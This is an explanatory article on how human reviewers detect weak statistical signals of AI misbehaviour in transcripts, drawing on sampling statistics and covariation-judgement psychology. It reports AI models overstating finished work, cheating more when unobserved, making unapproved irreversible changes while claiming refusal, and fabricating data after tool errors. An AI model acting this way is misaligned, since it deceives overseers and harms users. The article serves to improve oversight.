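# Human reviewers and weak statistical signs of AI misbehaviour

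## What makes a sign of misbehaviour statistically weak

Much of the work of checking an AI model for misbehaviour is reading transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one conversation, or of one run in which the model acts as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It contains the instructions, the model's messages and actions, and the output of its tools. Some misbehaviour is obvious from a single transcript, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. Other misbehaviour is noticeable only when a reviewer compares many transcripts. For example, an agent that describes half-finished work as finished may have made an honest mistake, and a reviewer would probably let it pass. If the agent does this twice as often when it expects nobody to check, it looks less like an honest mistake. Evidence like this is called a weak signal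 because it is so rare, small or loosely correlated that one transcript reveals little.

Reviewers can seldom read every transcript. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes tests in which agents built on nine models attempted 71 hacking exercises and produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel. At one transcript a day, a reviewer would need more than seventeen years to read them all. The institute, a UK government body, usually reports the share of tasks an agent solves, but it warns that agents with similar pass rates may still differ in how often they misreport their progress.

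Reviewers read samples of transcripts. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend drawing them either at random or strategically, for instance by taking extra runs that hit errors or succeeded suspiciously fast. A strategic sample is more likely to contain something odd, but the share of odd cases in it no longer estimates their share in the whole collection unless the reviewer corrects for how the sample was drawn. Dubois and colleagues also hold that establishing a trend across transcripts requires systematic statistical analysis, not just reading. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that in AI oversight generally, signals may "emerge only at aggregate levels". They therefore distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which somebody watches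 the system's behaviour over many tasks.

In an invented example, a company keeps 1,000 transcripts of a coding agent. The instructions in 400 of them include a notice that nobody will check the work. The agent overstates its results in 24 of those 400 transcripts and in 18 of the other 600.

| | Overstates | Does not overstate | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice present | 24 | 376 | 400 | 6% |
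| Notice absent | 18 | 582 | 600 | 3% |
| All transcripts | 42 | 958 | 1,000 | 4.2% |

A reviewer who reads 50 of these transcripts at random should expect about two incidents (50 × 0.042 = 2.1), and roughly one such sample in nine contains none. A typical sample has 20 transcripts with the notice, with 1.2 expected incidents, and 30 without it, with 0.9 expected incidents. Chance largely decides the comparison at these numbers, and in about four such samples out of ten, the rate with the notice is no higher than the rate without it.

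A sign of misbehaviour can be statistically weak in three ways. A rare act occurs in only one run out of hundreds or thousands, so most samples contain no instance of it, even though a single instance may be serious and obvious. A small shift is a change in how often the model does something common, such as flattering the user in 55% of replies instead of 50%. Every sample then contains many instances, but none of them alone is evidence of the change. A conditional behaviour, like the overstatement in the table, occurs somewhat more often in one circumstance than in another. A reviewer has to keep track of four numbers at once to notice it.

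### Rare acts

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of all transcripts, the chance that n random transcripts all lack it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that they contain at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the 4.2% rate in the table, 70 transcripts have a 95% chance of containing a case. If a behaviour occurs in one transcript in 1,000, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no cases (0.999^200 = 0.82), and a reviewer would need about 3,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of at least one.

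A random sample with no cases of misbehaviour can't rule out a low rate of it. When n random transcripts contain no cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3/n. Finding no cases in 200 transcripts is therefore compatible with a rate as high as about 1.5%, or one run in 67.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies this reasoning to people. In its audits, researchers explain, without AI help, the AI-assisted work they are responsible for. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. So few audits are enough only because the failure rate is high. At a rate of 1%, the same chance requires 459 audits.

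Repeating a single task helps when misbehaviour is rare overall but concentrated in particular tasks. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models several times on each of twenty office-administration tasks, comparing the database before and after every run to detect unauthorised and irreversible changes. No model did such damage on every run of any task. The most capable model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on only one task, where it pushed through a change that needed a committee's approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run of the task would miss the problem 84% of the time, while eighteen runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who did not know which task to check would need 360 runs to repeat all twenty tasks eighteen times.

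### Small shifts

Suppose an older version of a model flatters the user in 50% of replies and a newer version does so in 55%. A reviewer who reads 50 replies from each should expect 25 flattering ones from the old version and 27.5 from the new. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 5, which is twice the expected difference of 2.5. In about a third of such comparisons, the reviewer will find no more flattering replies from the new version than from the old.

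To work out how many replies are enough, a researcher has to fix two error rates. The usual convention is a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false positive one time in twenty when nothing has changed, and 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real change of the stated size four times out of five. The number needed in each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

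With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.55, this comes to about 1,560 replies from each version. The number is large because the gap is squared in the denominator, so half the gap needs about four times the sample. Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues (2025) used the same convention for the psychology experiments in *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions* and arrived at 64 people per group, because they were planning for a difference of half a standard deviation. A move from 50% to 55% is a tenth of a standard deviation, which is five times smaller and needs about 25 times as many cases.

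The case of the overstating agent is similar. Reliably distinguishing a 3% rate from a 6% rate requires about 750 transcripts per group, but the company has only 400 in one group and 600 in the other. If 3% and 6% were the agent's true rates, new samples of the same sizes would show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level only about six times in ten.

### Behaviour that depends on a condition

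The simplest measure of the link between the notice and the overstatement is the contingency difference, or delta P: the rate of the behaviour when the condition is present minus its rate when the condition is absent. With the four cells of the table lettered A and B in the upper row and C and D in the lower, Barreiro and colleagues give it as

ΔP = A/(A + B) − C/(C + D)

which here is 24/400 − 18/600 = 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the condition makes no difference to the rate.

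Delta P has a direction, as *Context and Time in Causal Learning* points out in comparing it with a correlation coefficient. Going from behaviour to condition gives another figure: 57% of the overstating transcripts carry the notice, against 39% of the rest, a gap of 0.18. The phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation for two yes-or-no variables, treats both directions alike:

φ = (AD − BC) / √[(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)] = 7,200 / 98,268 ≈ 0.07

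The correlation of 0.07 is also the geometric mean of the two gaps, √(0.03 × 0.18). It is tiny, even though the rate of overstatement is twice as high with the notice. Overstatement is uncommon either way, so knowing whether the notice was there barely helps predict whether a particular transcript contains overstatement.

A chi-squared test shows how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If the notice made no difference, 4.2% of each group should overstate, which is 16.8 transcripts with the notice and 25.2 without. For each of the four cells, the test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides it by the expected count, then adds up the four results. In a two-by-two table, this sum equals the number of cases times phi squared, here about 5.4. If there were no real association, chance would produce a value at least that large about 2%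 of the time (p ≈ 0.02). The same proportions in a sample of 50 would give a chi-squared of about 0.27 and a p of about 0.6.

That 2% assumes that the transcripts are independent, but agent transcripts often aren't, because repeated runs of one task tend to resemble each other. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a pipeline for auditing AI systems, makes the same assumption when it gives intervals for its rates. In one pool of Khurdi's data, the correlation between repeated runs of the same model on the same task was 0.21. If the company's 1,000 transcripts came from 100 tasks run ten times each, with each task run either always with the notice or always without it, a correlation of that size would leave the equivalent of about 340 independent transcripts, and p would rise to about 0.17. *ASSERT* adds that extra transcripts make the estimate more precise only for the mix of cases in the audit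 and do not extend it to ordinary users.

Delta P also doesn't establish a cause. The company may have left out checks on its hardest jobs, and the difficulty of those jobs may have led to the overstatement. An experiment removes that doubt by changing only the condition. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a set of 60 programming tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so any pass meant the model had cheated. It cheated on 22 of them. When an added sentence said that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, it cheated on 8 of the 60, and when the sentence said that a person would review it, it cheated on 6. Delta P for the AI-reviewer notice is −0.23, nearly eight times the size of the gap in the invented table, and 60 tasks were more than enough to detect it.

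Most conditional effects will not be so large, and an average can hide how they vary between models. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports an experiment with four models in which only the output of a faulty tool varied. The agents made up information in 35.2% of cases after misleading partial data and in 16.0% after an explicit denial. The two rates were 25% and 0% for the DeepSeek model, and 37% and 33% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama rates came from 27 tasks with three runs each, but confirming a four-point gap between rates of that size would take more than 2,000 runs in each condition.

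### Sensitivity and criterion

All these calculations take the labels for granted: somebody has decided, correctly, which 42 transcripts overstate. Signal detection theory describes how well a person makes such decisions. The hit rate H is the share of real cases that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of innocent transcripts that the reviewer flags as well. Sensitivity, or d-prime, is

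d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who cannot tell the two apart has H equal to F and a d-prime of zero. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer demands before saying yes, and its usual measure is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], with higher values for stricter reviewers.

Suppose two reviewers each read all 1,000 transcripts. The first flags 34 of the 42 overstatements and 96 of the 958 innocent transcripts, which gives a d-prime (sensitivity) of about 2.2 and a criterion of 0.2. The second flags 23 overstatements and 19 innocent transcripts, which gives about the same d-prime but a higher criterion, about 1.0. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this framework to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Training or a better display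 may raise sensitivity, whereas instructions and incentives can change the criterion, which also tends to shift towards "no" when targets are rare. The share of flagged transcripts that are real cases also depends on the base rate.

Labelling errors also weaken the pattern across transcripts. If each reviewer errs equally often with and without the notice, the expected gap between the groups shrinks from 0.03 to 0.03 × (H − F). The chi-squared would then be about 1.0 with the lenient reviewer's labels and 1.5 with the strict reviewer's, compared with 5.4 with correct labels. Both reviewers are competent readers, but neither set of labels would reveal that the notice matters. Automated judges have the same problem, and long checklists make it worse. *ASSERT* notes that if a judge applies k criteria, each with an independent false-positive rate α, the chance of at least one false flag on a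 transcript is 1 − (1 − α)^k. With five criteria at 1% each, the judge would wrongly flag 4.9% of clean transcripts.

This is one reason to keep reading episodes even when software does the counting. For *Soei* (2026), a study of AI software engineering, the first author checked successive versions of an automatic classifier by drawing 30 random episodes and reading what the agent did after its last edit to the code. Reading the raw sequence of actions revealed, among other mistakes, that the author had misread the copying of a script to another machine as a test run. The author says aggregate rates would not have revealed this.

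### The ideal observer

A reviewer may miss a pattern because the sample held too little evidence for anyone to detect it, or because the reviewer failed to use the evidence that was there. Perception researchers separate these two causes with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the available information. *The Bayesian boom* describes the method as specifying optimal performance for a given input and then comparing people's performance with it. In vision research, according to *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding*, the method distinguishes losses in what the eye records from inefficiency in the decisions that follow.

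The same method applies to the coding agent. Suppose two accounts are equally likely: either the agent overstates in 6% of runs with the notice and 3% without, or it overstates in 4.2% regardless. The ideal observer calculates how probable the observed counts are under each account and picks the account that makes them more probable. With correct labels for 20 transcripts with the notice and 30 without, it is right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With correct labels for all 1,000, it is right about 87% of the time. The corresponding d-prime values for the judgement about the whole batch are about 0.5 and 2.3.

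A reviewer who reads those 50 transcripts and answers correctly 60% of the time has therefore done as well as anyone can, and only more transcripts would help. A reviewer who has all 1,000 and is right 69% of the time, a d-prime of 1, has wasted about four-fifths of the evidence, because the ideal observer would reach that score with about 190 transcripts. A tally or a better display might help the reviewer use more of the evidence. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction when they ask whether the relevant cues are available to overseers before asking whether overseers detect them and interpret them correctly.

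Even an ideal observer can judge only from the record. In Khurdi's tests, one family of models made the forbidden change while saying it had refused. Someone grading from the transcripts would count those runs as safe refusals, and only comparing the database before and after revealed the damage.

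## How well people judge whether two things go together

A reviewer who has enough evidence may still fail to see the pattern in it. Psychologists have studied this failure since the 1960s by showing people pairs of observations, such as a symptom and a disease, and asking whether the two go together. Two things covary if they occur together more or less often than they would by chance. In *Informal covariation assessment*, Jennings, Amabile and Ross (1982) asked how well laypeople judge covariation, and compared people's judgements from data with their judgements from beliefs about the world.

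### Judging from data and judging from belief

For the judgements from data, Jennings and colleagues wanted material that nobody would have a theory about. They used unlabelled pairs of numbers and, according to *Effects of Expectancy on Assessing Covariation in Data* (Billman, Bornstein and Richards, 1992), pictures of men and walking sticks of various heights. *Prediction and judgment as indicators of sensitivity to covariation of continuous variables* (Well, Boyce and colleagues, 1988) describes the number task in most detail. Each participant briefly studied ten pairs, said whether the relationship was positive or negative, and then marked its strength on a 100-point scale that ran from "no relationship" to "perfect relationship". The true correlation, r, varied from 0 to 1 between sets.

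The ratings varied widely from person to person, and on average they were low. People placed correlations as high as 0.4 in the bottom 10 to 15 points of the scale, and their average rating did not reach the midpoint until r approached 0.85. The averages roughly followed the curve

rating = 100 × (1 − √(1 − r²))

which gives these values:

| True correlation | Rating on the curve |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 |
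| 0.4 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 40 |
| 0.85 | 47 |
| 0.95 | 69 |
| 1 | 100 |

*Difficulties in assessing variance, covariance, and correlation* reports that people had difficulty recognising a positive relationship when the correlation was below about 0.6 to 0.7, and that they barely detected correlations between 0.2 and 0.4. This unsigned summary from Queen Mary University of London appears to describe the same experiments.

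For the judgements from belief, participants saw no data. They estimated how strongly two things go together in people generally, such as two measures of honesty or two personal habits, and the researchers compared these estimates with correlations from earlier studies. According to the same summary, participants correctly judged the direction of these relationships and which were stronger. They evidently understood what a correlation was and could use the scale, but they had trouble estimating a correlation from a set of cases.

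### How much the data could have told them

Some of the low ratings are defensible. The term √(1 − r²) in the curve is the share of the spread in one variable that remains after the best straight-line prediction from the other. A correlation of 0.4 therefore reduces the typical prediction error by only 8%, and a correlation of 0.85 roughly halves it. Someone who takes "strength" to mean usefulness for prediction would give ratings close to the ones Jennings and colleagues collected. Well and colleagues make the related point, which they credit to the psychologist Jennifer Crocker, that r is not obviously the right standard for such ratings.

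Ten pairs also provide little evidence about whether two numbers are related in general. In a sample of ten, a correlation has to reach 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, which is close to the level at which people began to recognise a relationship. If people were judging whether the numbers were related beyond those ten pairs, they were about as cautious as a statistician would be.

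Well and colleagues gave people much more data. Forty undergraduates judged the relationship between commuting distance and work efficiency at three invented companies, with 60 employees each and correlations of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Half of the students watched the pairs appear and could then look at all 60 for as long as they liked. This half gave the three companies average ratings of 30, 33 and 57. The first two ratings are almost the same, even though, with 60 pairs, chance is very unlikely to explain a correlation of 0.6 or the gap between 0.6 and 0.1.

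The averages make the observers look somewhat worse than they were individually, because the observers used the scale very differently. Some kept all their ratings high and others kept them low. Eleven of the 20 still put the three companies in the right order.

### Unequal weight on the four cells

When both variables are yes-or-no, as with the notice and the overstatement, a judge has to combine all four cells of the two-by-two table: A (both present), B and C (only one present) and D (both absent). *Judgment of Covariation* (Mata, 2016) reports two studies in which people ranked the cells' importance to the judgement in the order A, B, C, D. People's actual judgements follow a similar order, with cell A influencing them most and cell D least.

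The Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund reported an extreme case in 1963. His participants looked once through 100 cards, each with one letter standing for a symptom and another for a diagnosis, and judged whether symptom A was useful for diagnosing F. He concluded that they relied only on the number of cards that showed both A and F. A second group could consult the whole list of pairs and did no better, so poor memory did not explain the result.

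Beyth-Marom (1982), in *Perception of correlation reexamined*, attributes much of the error to the instructions, which told participants to "concentrate entirely on symptom A and diagnosis F". In 1965, William Ward and Herbert Jenkins had asked people how much control cloud seeding had over rain. Their instructions described complete control as rain whenever one seeds and no rain whenever one does not, and participants relied on cells A (seeding and rain) and D (no seeding and no rain). In both experiments, people used the cells that the instructions drew their attention to.

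Beyth-Marom then tested what people take the word "relationship" to mean. She gave 273 volunteers a sentence stating that there was a strong relationship between two variables and asked them to choose among five interpretations. Only about one in eight chose the correct one, a comparison of two percentages. The wrong answers depended on how the variables were named. When each variable was something present or absent, such as a symptom or a disease, about a third of the volunteers chose an interpretation that ignored every animal without the disease. When each variable had two named values, such as light or dark colouring and high or low temperature, fewer than 6% chose the equivalent interpretation.

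McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007), in *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment*, defend the extra weight on cell A. They suppose that people treat the cases as evidence about a wider population and ask how strongly each case favours a relationship over no relationship. Suppose that each variable is present in 10% of cases and that the correlation is either 0.5 or zero. The probability of each kind of case under the two hypotheses is then:

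| Case | If r = 0.5 | If r = 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both present | 0.055 | 0.01 | 5.5 |
| B: only the first present | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| C: only the second present | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| D: both absent | 0.855 | 0.81 | 1.06 |

One case of joint presence multiplies the odds of a relationship by 5.5, while a case of joint absence hardly changes them. When presence is rare, it makes sense to pay most attention to cell A, the cases of joint presence. McKenzie and Mikkelsen argue that presence usually is rare, since most things are not red and most people do not have a fever.

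If people favour joint presence because presence is usually rare, they should favour joint absence when absence is rare. McKenzie and Mikkelsen tested this with 160 students. The students first learned from 50 profiles that a gene variant and a personality trait were each present in either 10% or 90% of people. They then chose which gave stronger evidence of a link, a person with both or a person with neither. When absence was clearly rare, they treated joint absence as more informative than joint presence, so people do not always discount absence. McKenzie and Mikkelsen suggest only that people adjust in the right direction, not that they weigh evidence optimally.

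### Seeing what one expects to see

Illusory correlation means seeing a link that is not in the data. The American psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman demonstrated it in the late 1960s with two tests that their chapter *Test results are what you think they are* describes as the most widely used psychological tests of any kind. One was the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws a human figure and the psychologist looks for signs of the patient's problems in it. The Chapmans asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which symptoms. They then showed undergraduates drawings paired with symptoms, arranged so that the links the clinicians had reported did not exist. According to *Illusory Correlation* (2021), the students reported the same links as the clinicians.

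The Chapmans obtained the same result in 1969 with the Rorschach test, in which patients say what they see in inkblots. The great majority of clinicians said that certain answers, such as feminine clothing, went with homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classed as a disorder. Undergraduates again reported the same links as the clinicians. The students had no patients to learn from, so they must have relied on ideas about what belongs together. The clinicians probably did too, despite their experience with patients.

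Lauren Alloy and Naomi Tabachnik reviewed many such experiments in 1984 and concluded that expectations and data together determine people's judgements. Billman and colleagues summarise the review as finding that people are sensitive to the true correlation only when they have no relevant belief or their belief agrees with the data. Alloy and Tabachnik also thought it rational to take prior beliefs into account, even if this leads people to describe the data inaccurately. McKenzie and Mikkelsen reply that taking prior beliefs into account does not conflict with accuracy, because a well-founded belief makes a judgement about the wider world more accurate, particularly when the new data are few.

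To separate the effects of different beliefs, Billman and colleagues gave 48 undergraduates sets of 15 observations with correlations of 0.5, zero or −0.5. The students expected the variables to rise together, to move in opposite directions or to be unrelated, or had no opinion about them. Students with no opinion did best. Those who expected a positive or negative relationship could still tell the sets apart, although their ratings leaned towards what they expected. Those who were sure that the variables were unrelated could barely tell the sets apart.

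Believing that two things are unrelated may be more dangerous for a reviewer than expecting a link between them. Expecting a link can lead to a false accusation, but a count of the cases would expose the error, whereas a reviewer who is sure that a feature of the instructions is irrelevant may never ask for a count.

Meaningful material does help in other ways. *Subject sensitivity to changes in task and stimulus characteristics* (Stone, 1989) cites a 1984 study by Jack Wright and Gregory Murphy in which people judged correlations better and more consistently when they had a theory about the data, even a wrong one. Billman and colleagues suggest that earlier studies confused whether the variables mean something to the judge with whether the judge already believes they are related.

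### Better predictions than ratings

People often use a relationship better than they describe it. The other half of the students in Well and colleagues' study predicted the work efficiency of 30 employees at each company from their commuting distance, and saw the right answer after each prediction. The best possible predictions would have risen by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 points of efficiency for every extra unit of distance. The students' predictions rose by an average of 0.07, 0.65 and 0.81 points. But the same students' average ratings of the strength of the relationships were 29, 42 and 61, not much better than the ratings of those who had only watched.

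The students' individual predictions were less accurate than their slopes. At the company with a true correlation of 0.6, their predictions correlated only 0.38 with the actual values, because their answers scattered around the line. But they would not have produced the right slope if they could not see the relationship at all.

Malmi (1986), in *Intuitive covariation estimation*, argued that people go wrong when they try to calculate and do better when they have no time to. He asked 142 students to imagine that they were guidance counsellors and showed them 100 pairs of three-digit test scores, at about a second per pair. The students then predicted the second score from ten new first scores. Malmi inferred from the predictions what correlation each group had, in effect, perceived:

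| True correlation | Correlation implied by predictions |
|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.41 |
| −0.01 | 0.51 |
| −0.43 | 0.17 |
| −0.61 | 0.19 |
| −1.00 | −0.08 |

In the first two rows, the students noticed moderate positive relationships after a hundred quick glances and even overestimated them, whereas Jennings and colleagues found low ratings. Malmi also tested pairs of lines, and words paired with lines, and in most cases the estimates followed the sign and size of the true correlation well.

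In the fourth row, students who saw unrelated scores predicted as though the correlation were 0.51, higher than the implied correlation when the true one was 0.20. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such impressions to detect misbehaviour. Malmi suspects that the instructions contributed, because asking for "a general idea about the relationship" implied that there was one. A reviewer told to look for a problem is in much the same position. In a second experiment, the implied correlation for unrelated scores was lower, at 0.27, and seeing all the pairs again did not reduce it further.

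The students also missed negative relationships between numbers, even a perfect one. A condition that makes misbehaviour less common produces a negative relationship, as when Ghosh's model cheated less after learning that somebody would review its work. The difficulty in Malmi's experiments was with numbers and may not extend to reading transcripts, but it is a reason to check whether a condition makes misbehaviour less common as well as whether it makes it more common.

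### Whether small samples help

In *Through a narrow window* (1995), Yaakov Kareev proposed, contrary to the usual view, that limited memory may help people avoid missing strong relationships by amplifying them. People can hold only a few cases in mind, so they judge from small samples. When two things really are correlated, the correlations in small samples have a skewed distribution, so most samples show a stronger relationship than the population does. If the true correlation is 0.4, for example, the median correlation in samples of seven is about 0.43, and the most likely value is about 0.6.

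The objection is that small samples also produce strong correlations where none exists. Suppose someone reports a relationship whenever the correlation in the sample exceeds 0.5, and the true correlation is either 0.4 or zero:

| Sample | Hits (true r = 0.4) | False alarms (true r = 0) | Sensitivity (d-prime) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 pairs | 43% | 13% | 1.0 |
| 28 pairs | 28% | 0.3% | 2.1 |

The smaller sample gives more hits, as Kareev's argument implies, but also about forty times as many false alarms. Its sensitivity is less than half that of the larger sample, and someone with 28 pairs could get more hits and still have fewer false alarms by lowering the threshold. Small samples help only someone who will not adjust the threshold and who minds misses much more than false alarms.

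Even that advantage is negligible when the signal is weak. If the true correlation is 0.07, as it is between the notice and the overstatement, the skew raises the median correlation in samples of seven by less than 0.01, while chance moves a sample's correlation up or down by about 0.4.

### Tables and scatterplots

How the data are presented matters because it determines how much work people have to do. Someone who sees cases one at a time has to remember them, sort them into the four cells of a two-by-two table and compare the cells. Someone given a list doesn't have to remember the cases, and someone given the completed table only has to compare the cells, as Beyth-Marom points out.

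In Ward and Jenkins's cloud-seeding experiment, people who saw only the table did much better than people who saw the cases one by one, and generally compared the two rates correctly. A third group saw the cases first and then the table, but the table did not help them. They kept relying on cells A and D, apparently because they had already formed an impression and did not revise it.

People who see the data in a table don't always make the right comparison either. Shaklee and Tucker (1980), in *A rule analysis of judgments of covariation between events*, designed sets of problems so that each person's pattern of right and wrong answers would reveal the rule they were using. The most common rule was to compare the confirming cases, A and D, with the disconfirming ones, B and C. According to figures Beyth-Marom obtained from them, 23% of people who saw tables compared the two rates correctly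 when the question was worded generally, and 42% did so when the answer form asked how likely the outcome was under each condition.

Variables that can take many values, such as the length of a run and a score for flattery, are usually displayed in a scatterplot, which shows each case as a dot whose position gives both values. Strahan and Hansen (1978), in *Underestimating Correlation from Scatterplots*, asked 80 students on a graduate-level statistics course and members of a psychology department to estimate the correlation, r, from 13 scatterplots of 200 points each. Even these judges gave estimates that were too low, particularly for correlations in the middle of the range. Their average estimates lay between r and r², which for a true correlation of 0.6 means between 0.36 and 0.6. That is still much better than when people saw pairs of numbers and rated a correlation of 0.6 at 20 out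 of 100, although the two scales are not strictly comparable and Strahan and Hansen's judges knew more statistics.

Later research on what people see in scatterplots, to which the Psychonomic Society's *From scatter (plot) to statistical perception* is an introduction, has tried to find the rule behind such estimates. The vision researcher Ronald Rensink proposed a version of Weber's law. In its original form, the law states that the smallest difference in weight that a person can feel is a fixed fraction of the weight. For scatterplots, the smallest noticeable difference in correlation is roughly proportional to the distance from a perfect correlation:

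smallest noticeable difference = k × (1/b − r)

where k and b are constants for each viewer, with b slightly below 1. The difference between 0.90 and 0.95 is therefore much easier to see than the difference between zero and 0.05. Scatterplots work best for strong relationships and worst for the weak ones that a reviewer is most likely to need help with.

People also respond to features of the data that r combines into a single number. Stone describes an experiment by David Lane and colleagues in which scatterplots had the same r but differed in the steepness of the trend and the scatter around it. Viewers gave higher ratings to plots with less scatter. In tables of the same data, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. In Stone's own experiment, 144 undergraduates worked from tables, and they paid more attention to scatter when the instructions used it to explain strength.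 Two reviewers could therefore disagree about the same data because they were told to look for different things.

### The 1,000 transcripts

None of these experiments used transcripts of AI models, so applying them to the company's 1,000 transcripts is an inference. The rules people use in the laboratory would lead to very different conclusions about the notice and the overstatement. The last column of the table below applies each rule to a second invented set of 1,000 transcripts, in which the notice makes practically no difference. In that set, 17 of the 400 transcripts with the notice contain an overstatement, as do 25 of the 600 without it.

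| Rule | Notice doubles the rate | Notice makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Count joint cases (A) | 24 of 1,000 | 17 of 1,000 |
| Compare A with B | 24 against 376 | 17 against 383 |
| Compare A + D with B + C | 606 against 394 | 592 against 408 |
| Compare the two rates | 6% against 3% | 4.3% against 4.2% |

A reviewer who counts only joint cases would probably dismiss both sets, since 24 and 17 are both small parts of 1,000. One who compares A with B would conclude that the agent is nearly always honest when it sees the notice, which is true but irrelevant. One who compares A + D with B + C, the most common rule in Shaklee and Tucker's experiments, would see a link in both sets, mainly because so many transcripts have neither the notice nor an overstatement. Only a reviewer who compares rates would find a difference between the two sets.

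McKenzie and Mikkelsen's reasoning suggests that a reviewer could concentrate on the 42 overstatements, provided that somebody supplies the share of all transcripts that contain the notice. One hypothesis is that the rates are 6% with the notice and 3% without it, and the other is that both are 4.2%. Each overstatement with the notice multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by about 1.43, and each one without it multiplies them by about 0.71. A transcript with no overstatement changes the odds by less than 2%. The notice appears in 57% of the overstatements and in 40% of all transcripts, and the first figure is uninformative without the second. If the notice had been in 600 of the 1,000 transcripts, the same 24 and 18 overstatements would mean rates of 4.0% with the notice and 4.5% without it.

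A reviewer reading the transcripts one at a time would have to notice a correlation of 0.07, far below the level at which people recognised a relationship between pairs of numbers. Calculating the two rates is easy once each transcript has a label. The wording of the reviewer's task should also matter. "Does the agent overstate its results when it thinks nobody will check?" directs attention to cell A, while "What share of transcripts contain an overstatement with the notice, and what share without it?" directs it to the right comparison. Ward and Jenkins's experiment also suggests showing reviewers the rates before they read any transcripts, because people who had already seen the cases one by one did not benefit from the table.

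## Learning from experience which cues matter

A reviewer of transcripts can usually use more than one cue, an observable feature that imperfectly predicts something the reviewer cannot observe directly. For example, an agent that overstates its results may have run no tests after its last edit, may sound unusually sure of itself, or may have seen a notice that nobody would check its work. With practice, a reviewer might learn how well each cue predicts misbehaviour.

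Psychologists study this kind of practice as multiple-cue probability learning. On each trial, a person predicts an outcome from several imperfect cues and, in the standard version, then learns the right answer. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications. Jan Smedslund, who later ran the experiment with symptom cards, published one of the earliest in 1955. He concluded that people learn to use several cues at once, but slowly, inefficiently and with large differences between individuals.

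A classic 1965 experiment gave a more favourable result. C. R. Peterson, Kenneth Hammond and D. A. Summers had 57 people predict a number from three cues over 200 trials. The researchers compared these predictions with those of the best linear formula, which multiplies each cue by a fixed weight and adds the results.

| | Best formula | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the best cue | 0.50 | 0.41 |
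| Weight on the middle cue | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Weight on the worst cue | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Correlation of predictions with outcomes | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The participants weighted the three cues a little too evenly but ranked them correctly, and the weights were clearly different after 40 trials. The same researchers tested 29 nurses on a task in which the best cue became worthless halfway through and the worthless one became the best. The nurses ranked the cues correctly within the first 20 trials, but after the change they did not rank them correctly until the third block of 20. A reviewer may similarly keep trusting old cues after a developer updates the model.

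### The lens model

These experiments rely on a framework by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured cues as a lens between a judge and the thing to be judged. On one side of the lens, the cues predict the truth. On the other, they predict what the judge will say. Researchers fit one linear formula to each side, using the same cues, and compare the two. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the resulting equation, which dates from 1964:

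rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| rₐ, achievement | Correlation between the judgements and the truth |
| Rₑ, predictability | Correlation between the truth and the best linear prediction of it from the cues |
| Rₛ, consistency | Correlation between the judgements and the linear formula that best reproduces them |
| G, matching | Correlation between the predictions of the two formulas |
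| C | Correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained |

The two square roots measure how much of the truth, and how much of the judgements, the formulas leave unexplained.

Suppose a reviewer scores transcripts by how much the agent overstated its work. The cues predict the true amount with Rₑ = 0.4, the reviewer's weights match the right ones with G = 0.7, consistency is Rₛ = 0.8, and C is zero. The reviewer's accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.22. If the reviewer applied the same flawed weights with perfect consistency, accuracy would rise to 0.28. Using the right weights as well would raise it to 0.40, the highest accuracy that any linear use of these cues could reach.

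The equation therefore separates the two reasons for missing a pattern. Rₑ measures how much evidence the cues contain, and G × Rₛ, here 0.56, measures how well the reviewer uses it. In Peterson's experiment, G works out at about 0.94 and Rₛ was about 0.90, so the participants lost slightly more by being inconsistent than by using the wrong weights. A low Rₛ could also mean that a judge consistently follows a nonlinear rule. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer checked this in 1978 by measuring how well people's repeated judgements of the same cases agreed. According to Holzworth, this agreement was very close to the usual measure of consistency, which means that much of the inconsistency was real.

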